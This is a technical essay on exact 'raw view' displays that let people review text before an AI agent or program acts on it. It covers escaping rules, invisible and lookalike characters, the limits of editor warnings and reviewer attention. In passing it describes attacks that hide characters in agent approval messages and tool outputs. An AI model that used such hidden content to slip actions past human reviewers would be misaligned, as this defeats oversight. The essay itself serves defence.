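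The following procedure uses the backslash as its escape character, as many programming languages do:

1. Decode the bytes strictly as UTF-8, without dropping or repairing anything. Write a byte that doesn't fit, such as FF, as `\x{FF}`.
2. Print the characters on an allow-list as they are, and write every other character as its code point, such as `\u{43E}`. The strictest list has only the 95 printable ASCII characters.
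3. Write each backslash in the text as two, `\\`.
4. Write a line end as `\n` and then start a new line. Write spaces at the end of a line, and any run of more than eight spaces, as `\s{n}`, where n is their number.
5. Set the direction of the whole box to left-to-right, whatever the language of the surrounding page.
6. Break long lines at a fixed width and mark each continuation in the margin, so that nothing scrolls out of sight sideways.
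7. State the number of bytes, characters and lines above the box, along with the size of any part not shown.
8. Store the original bytes with their digest. After approval, check the digest and pass those bytes to the consumer.

The program has to do all the escaping in one pass over the original characters. If it wrote the codes first and doubled the backslashes afterwards, `\u{43E}` would become `\\u{43E}`, which stands for seven ordinary characters instead of one Cyrillic letter.

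The review display should show unusual line-ending characters, such as U+2028, with both a visible code and a line break. The Unicode Consortium says that an editor may warn about an unexpected line break but must never remove or ignore it.

A list of forbidden characters would leave more text readable, but it is hard to complete. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* displayed 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file (a plain-text table), and 130 were invisible. The researchers warn that this result can change with the context, because some browsers and editors show a symbol or a space for invisible characters.

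Some blanks are neither control nor format characters. Unicode classifies the blank Braille pattern as a symbol and the Hangul filler, a blank in the Korean alphabet, as a letter. When Kodathala and colleagues put hundreds of these blanks into an MCP approval message, the blanks reached the user's program unchanged. A filter for control and format characters would have missed them, but an allow-list turns each one into a code.

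### A worked example

Take the folder path `notes\old`, written with a Cyrillic o and followed by one space and a line end. An ordinary text box shows only "notes\old". The algorithm processes its 12 bytes as follows:

| Part of the text | Bytes | In the raw view |
|---|---|---|
| n | 6E | `n` |
| Cyrillic o | D0 BE | `\u{43E}` |
| tes | 74 65 73 | `tes` |
| backslash | 5C | `\\` |
| old | 6F 6C 64 | `old` |
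| space | 20 | `\s{1}` |
| line end | 0A | `\n` |

The reviewer sees `n\u{43E}tes\\old\s{1}\n` under the heading "12 bytes, 11 characters, 1 line, nothing omitted". The ordinary path, with a Latin o and no final space, would appear as `notes\\old\n`.

Doubling the backslash may look like needless clutter, but without it two different texts can produce the same view:

| Text | Length | If backslashes stay single | If backslashes are double |
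|---|---|---|---|
| "notes" with a Cyrillic o | 6 bytes | `n\u{43E}tes` | `n\u{43E}tes` |
| the same word with the code typed out in ASCII | 11 bytes | `n\u{43E}tes` | `n\\u{43E}tes` |

If literal backslashes were not doubled, only the length in the heading would distinguish an escaped character from text that spells out the same escape, and few people would count the characters to check it. The caret notation of `cat -v` has the same fault, since it shows both an escape character and the literal text `^[` as `^[`.

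With double backslashes, a program can turn the view back into the original bytes. Let D be a decoder that ignores the line breaks added for layout, treats each backslash as the start of one code, and takes every other character as itself. Then D(V(b)) = b for every text b. If two texts have the same view, V(b) = V(b′), it follows that

b = D(V(b)) = D(V(b′)) = b′,

so they were the same text. The interface can also run D on each view before displaying it, and stop if the result differs from the stored bytes. This would catch many programming mistakes.

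The proof covers which characters appear in the text, but it doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can tell them apart. Lowercase l, capital I and the digit 1 are all on the allow-list, so the interface needs a font that distinguishes them clearly.

Code with many backslashes becomes harder to read when each one appears twice. An interface could leave them single and put its own codes in coloured boxes, since the text can't set its own colour. But coloured boxes, unlike doubled backslashes, no longer distinguish the codes from the text if someone copies the view as plain text, prints it in black and white or listens to it with a screen reader.

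Someone who copies `n\u{43E}tes` from the raw view into a shell pastes the escape code instead of the letter it represents. The interface therefore needs a button that copies the stored bytes.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) changes what the model receives rather than what the reviewer sees. It renders each tool output as an image of black text on a white background and gives the model that image in place of the text. A character that leaves no trace in the image can't reach the model. This can work for a consumer that only reads, but not for a shell, which needs the bytes themselves.

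### Four ways to arrange the review

An exact view doesn't have to be the only one on the screen. The main choices are:

| Design | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw view alone | shows every character in stored order | long prose is tiring to read, and the final layout is missing |
| Formatted view with warnings | easy to read | misses anything the detector doesn't recognise |
| Both side by side | lets the reviewer compare the result with its source | takes more space, and people may read only the formatted side |
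| Plain text or a fixed schema only | leaves fewer places for hidden content | can't express everything users want |

For an email or a README, it is usually best to show the formatted version and its source side by side. The reviewer needs to check the formatted version because readers will see it, but a comment or link address may appear only in the source. The program must render both views from the same stored bytes. It can also link each formatted paragraph to its source and let the reviewer jump to the next passage of code or hidden text.

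Software can do part of the comparison. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw bytes with a normalised version and raising an alert if normalising removed any control or format characters. This check would not catch lookalike letters. For generated code and database queries, the paper also recommends showing invisible characters as codes and asking for confirmation before passing the text on.

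For code, the raw view can be the main view, since programmers already read the source. In an all-ASCII program, the reviewer would notice few differences beyond the marks at the line ends and the double backslashes. Colouring comments and instructions is harmless as long as it doesn't hide or move anything.

Data is easiest to show when a schema limits what each field can hold. If a date field accepts only digits and hyphens in the form `2026-10-07`, every accepted date is visible and unambiguous without escaping. The interface supplies the field names, puts the values in quotation marks, and rejects unknown or repeated fields. Agent Step-Up's card works much like this. A message field still needs escaping because it can hold any text.

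Restricting prose to plain text, or to the small Markdown subset suggested for chat answers, removes comments and hidden link addresses. Lookalike letters and trailing spaces remain, so the program still has to escape them.

### What current editors and code hosts show

Most current tools display ordinary text and mark only characters flagged as suspicious. The Trojan Source website recommended this approach for editors and code hosts, with symbols or warnings for direction controls and lookalikes. Marking makes many problems visible, but different texts can still produce the same view because unmarked characters can look alike.

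GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced the banner for direction controls and told users they could ignore it if they had used the characters intentionally. On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a warning for hidden Unicode text in general. Two weeks later, it added one to the page that shows a single commit.

GitHub advises opening the file in an editor such as Visual Studio Code, which displays the characters that caused the warning, and checking that they are necessary. The reviewer therefore has to leave the review page to see them.

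The editor may not show these characters either. Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) introduced highlighting for uncommon invisible characters and for characters that resemble ASCII, but left Markdown files out by default. Unless a later version has changed this, a user who follows GitHub's advice for a suspicious README may see no highlights in it. The same applies to the instruction files that agents load, which are often Markdown.

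Visual Studio Code also warns that its highlighting can't detect every deceptive use of Unicode, partly because the result depends on the user's font and language settings. A user who wants to get closer to an exact view can combine several features:

- Open the project in Restricted Mode, which the 2021 notes recommend for reviewing code because it highlights every character outside ASCII.
- Turn on highlighting for Markdown files.
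- Set "Render Whitespace" to "all". According to *How to turn on invisible characters in VScode*, the editor otherwise marks spaces and tabs only in selected text.
- Install an extension that marks line ends. The extension *VS Code Gremlins* puts an icon beside each line with a suspicious character, but refers users to a separate plugin for line ends.

Direction controls have a separate setting. According to *What's new and improved in Visual Studio Code 1.62* (2021), the editor has shown them by default since that version.

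Diff tools can mark a line as changed without making the change visible. Heise's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* describes an example by Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download program curl. He replaced a g in a web address with an Armenian letter that looks like it. GitHub's diff coloured the passage red, but the two versions looked the same. The raw view would show the Armenian letter as a code.

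A diff can also miss a change in encoding. The pound sign is the single byte A3 in Windows-1252 and the two bytes C2 A3 in UTF-8. Microsoft (2024) describes a file containing the line "It costs £1." that someone had converted from one encoding to the other. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's code-hosting service, reported only whitespace differences, then showed no changes when the user asked to see them. If someone had also edited another line, it showed only that edit. The encoding change can garble text in a program that still reads the file in its original encoding.

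Strict decoding makes this difference visible. The raw view would show `It costs \x{A3}1.` for the old file, because the byte A3 alone isn't valid UTF-8, and `It costs \u{A3}1.` for the new one.

Explanations can also be missing on mobile devices. Atlassian highlights direction controls in Bitbucket, Jira and Confluence, and explains the highlight when the user hovers over it. Its mobile apps and mobile web pages show the highlight without the explanation. Someone reviewing on a phone needs the character's code or a short label in the text itself.

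For terminals, Kicksecure's *Invisible Malicious Unicode Risks* describes stdisplay, a set of commands that remove non-ASCII characters and escape sequences from untrusted text before displaying it. It also describes a search command that lists every line containing such characters. Like `grep`, this command returns zero when it finds a match, so a build script that treats zero as "all clear" would accept text containing these characters and reject clean text.

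Few agent programs offer anything comparable. Of the ten runtimes Kodathala and colleagues examined, only OpenClaw came with an approval card that escapes invisible characters and limits the text's length.

### Whether people notice the marks

The evidence on reviewers is much weaker than the evidence on software. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites an experiment in which several developers missed a well-known and easily detected vulnerability while reviewing code. When the researchers told developers that the change contained a vulnerability, many more found it. In another experiment it cites, which tested security instructions and checklists, developers' attitude to the task affected what they detected.

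These results suggest that precise marks work better than general reminders to be careful. Showing a code at the exact place in a line is like telling the reviewer that something is there. But the developers were looking for programming mistakes, not unusual characters, and they knew that the researchers' warning was true. A reviewer who has seen a hundred harmless marks may not treat the next one as those developers treated the warning.

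In the experiment with 80 volunteers, showing the exact arguments instead of a short description reduced approvals of unsafe actions by about 12 percentage points. This is only a rough estimate because the experiment was small. By the usual formula, a study would need about 280 independent decisions per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, and each group made only 120. Decisions by the same person aren't independent, so a study would need more than 280.

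None of these experiments measured how often people notice a code such as `\u{43E}`, or how accurately they proofread a letter in its raw form. A useful test would give people the same texts in each of the four designs, plant a difference in some of them, and record misses, false alarms and time. It should also run for several weeks, since people may start to ignore marks they noticed on the first day.

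People already seem to switch off marks that appear too often. Halonen (2024), in *VSCode unicode characters highlight box*, told other users of Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, how to disable the highlighting because it put orange boxes around common mathematical symbols. In *Why some characters are marked out?*, someone translating a game in the editor Cursor received the same advice. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how many people do this.

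Visual Studio Code (2022) stopped highlighting lookalike and invisible characters when the surrounding text is visibly in another script, to reduce false alarms. Microsoft's *Interface IUnicodeHighlightOptions* lists further settings, which can exempt particular characters or the usual characters of a language, and treat comments and strings differently in untrusted projects. These exceptions are preferable to turning highlighting off, although each one allows some characters to pass unmarked.

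### Arabic, Hebrew and other scripts

The strictest allow-list makes most of the world's writing unreadable. A Cyrillic letter takes up seven characters when shown as a code, so a Russian text of 2,000 letters would grow to 14,000 characters. This may be acceptable for a file name but not for correspondence someone has to check.

The allow-list should include the letters of the language the reviewer expects. The program can still show a Cyrillic letter inside a Latin word as a code. But some whole words look alike, such as the English "cop" and the Russian "сор", which means litter. The interface also needs to mark which alphabet each word uses, for example with an underline that the text can't produce. The Unicode Consortium advises against highlighting every character that resembles an ASCII letter, because users of other scripts would get so many false alarms that they'd have to turn the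 feature off.

Text direction is harder to handle, because a program can't simply print Arabic letters from left to right in stored order. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, the Arabic words for "forbidden father" look like a badly drawn "welcome" when printed this way.

Replacing direction controls with codes can also change the meaning. Another Unicode Consortium example is an Arabic sentence that says YouTube is a subsidiary of Google, with both company names in Latin letters. Two invisible controls keep the parts in the right order. If a program replaces the controls with codes but prints the Arabic letters normally, the sentence appears to say that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. The Consortium therefore recommends marking such characters while keeping their effect on the text.

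A side-by-side view can show the formatted text on one side and the raw text on the other, with each piece of raw text on its own numbered line in stored order. For example, "YouTube" might be on the first line, an Arabic phrase on the second and "Google" on the third. The reviewer can then check both the meaning and the order of the underlying text.

### Emoji and necessary invisible characters

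Many languages normally use invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains that Persian sometimes needs a zero-width non-joiner to stop two letters from connecting. Thai and Khmer don't put visible spaces between words, so writers can use a zero-width space to mark where a line may break. Deleting these characters would damage the text, and printing a long code for each would make it hard to read.

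The Unicode Consortium suggests marking joiners with a thin bar drawn over the text, as Notepad does. The Consortium prefers no mark where a joiner has its expected effect, because the shape of the letters already shows that it is there. Where a joiner has no effect, as between two English letters, readers can see from the bar that something is out of place.

An emoji can also combine several characters. The emoji for a family of three can consist of a man, a woman and a girl with a joiner after each of the first two, which the raw view would show as five codes. The codes are appropriate in a command, where emoji are rare, but in a chat message the program could show recognised emoji sequences as pictures and escape everything else.

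A proposal for the Unicode standard would help to tell the two apart. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, list places where an invisible character can't have a sensible meaning, such as an emoji tag outside a valid emoji sequence or two identical joiners in a row. They propose that software show a misplaced character as a missing glyph, usually an empty box, instead of ignoring it. They proposed the change for Unicode 18.0, which was expected on 15 September 2026, according to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*.

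The proposal would make ordinary displays safer but wouldn't replace a raw view. Every misplaced character would appear as the same empty box, so different bytes could still look alike. Freytag and colleagues would also keep hiding a single variation selector, a character that selects a particular form of the letter before it, even when that combination has no defined meaning. They would do this because a future version of Unicode may define it, and older programs need to display the text sensibly until then.

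### Long files

Nobody can review 10,000 lines character by character. For a change to an existing file, the interface can show a diff, but the diff should compare bytes and show escaped text on both sides. Otherwise the reviewer may see two identical lines, as in Stenberg's example. The heading can also show the number of codes in the whole file and include a button that jumps to the next one.

The raw view makes unusual characters quick to find but doesn't help with a mistake in ordinary letters. A wrong folder name on line 4,000 looks the same there as in any editor. A project can reduce the risk by limiting the size of each change so that reviewers have time to read it.

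### Text that stays unintelligible

An exact view can show every character of an encoded message without making it understandable. For example, `bm90ZXM=` is the word "notes" in Base64, a common way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters. All eight characters are on the allow-list, so the algorithm displays them unchanged and there is no display gap, but most reviewers would not know what they were approving.

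The interface can decode common formats and show the result in a separate box, labelled with the decoding method. The decoded text needs the same escaping as the original because it may also contain invisible characters. If the result is still encoded, the interface can decode it again, up to a stated limit, and show when it has stopped.

Showing the exact text can't make encrypted data or compiled programs readable. If the reviewer expects a particular file from a trusted publisher, the review program can compare the file's digest with the publisher's. If a model wrote the content, it is often simpler to reject it and ask for the readable source.
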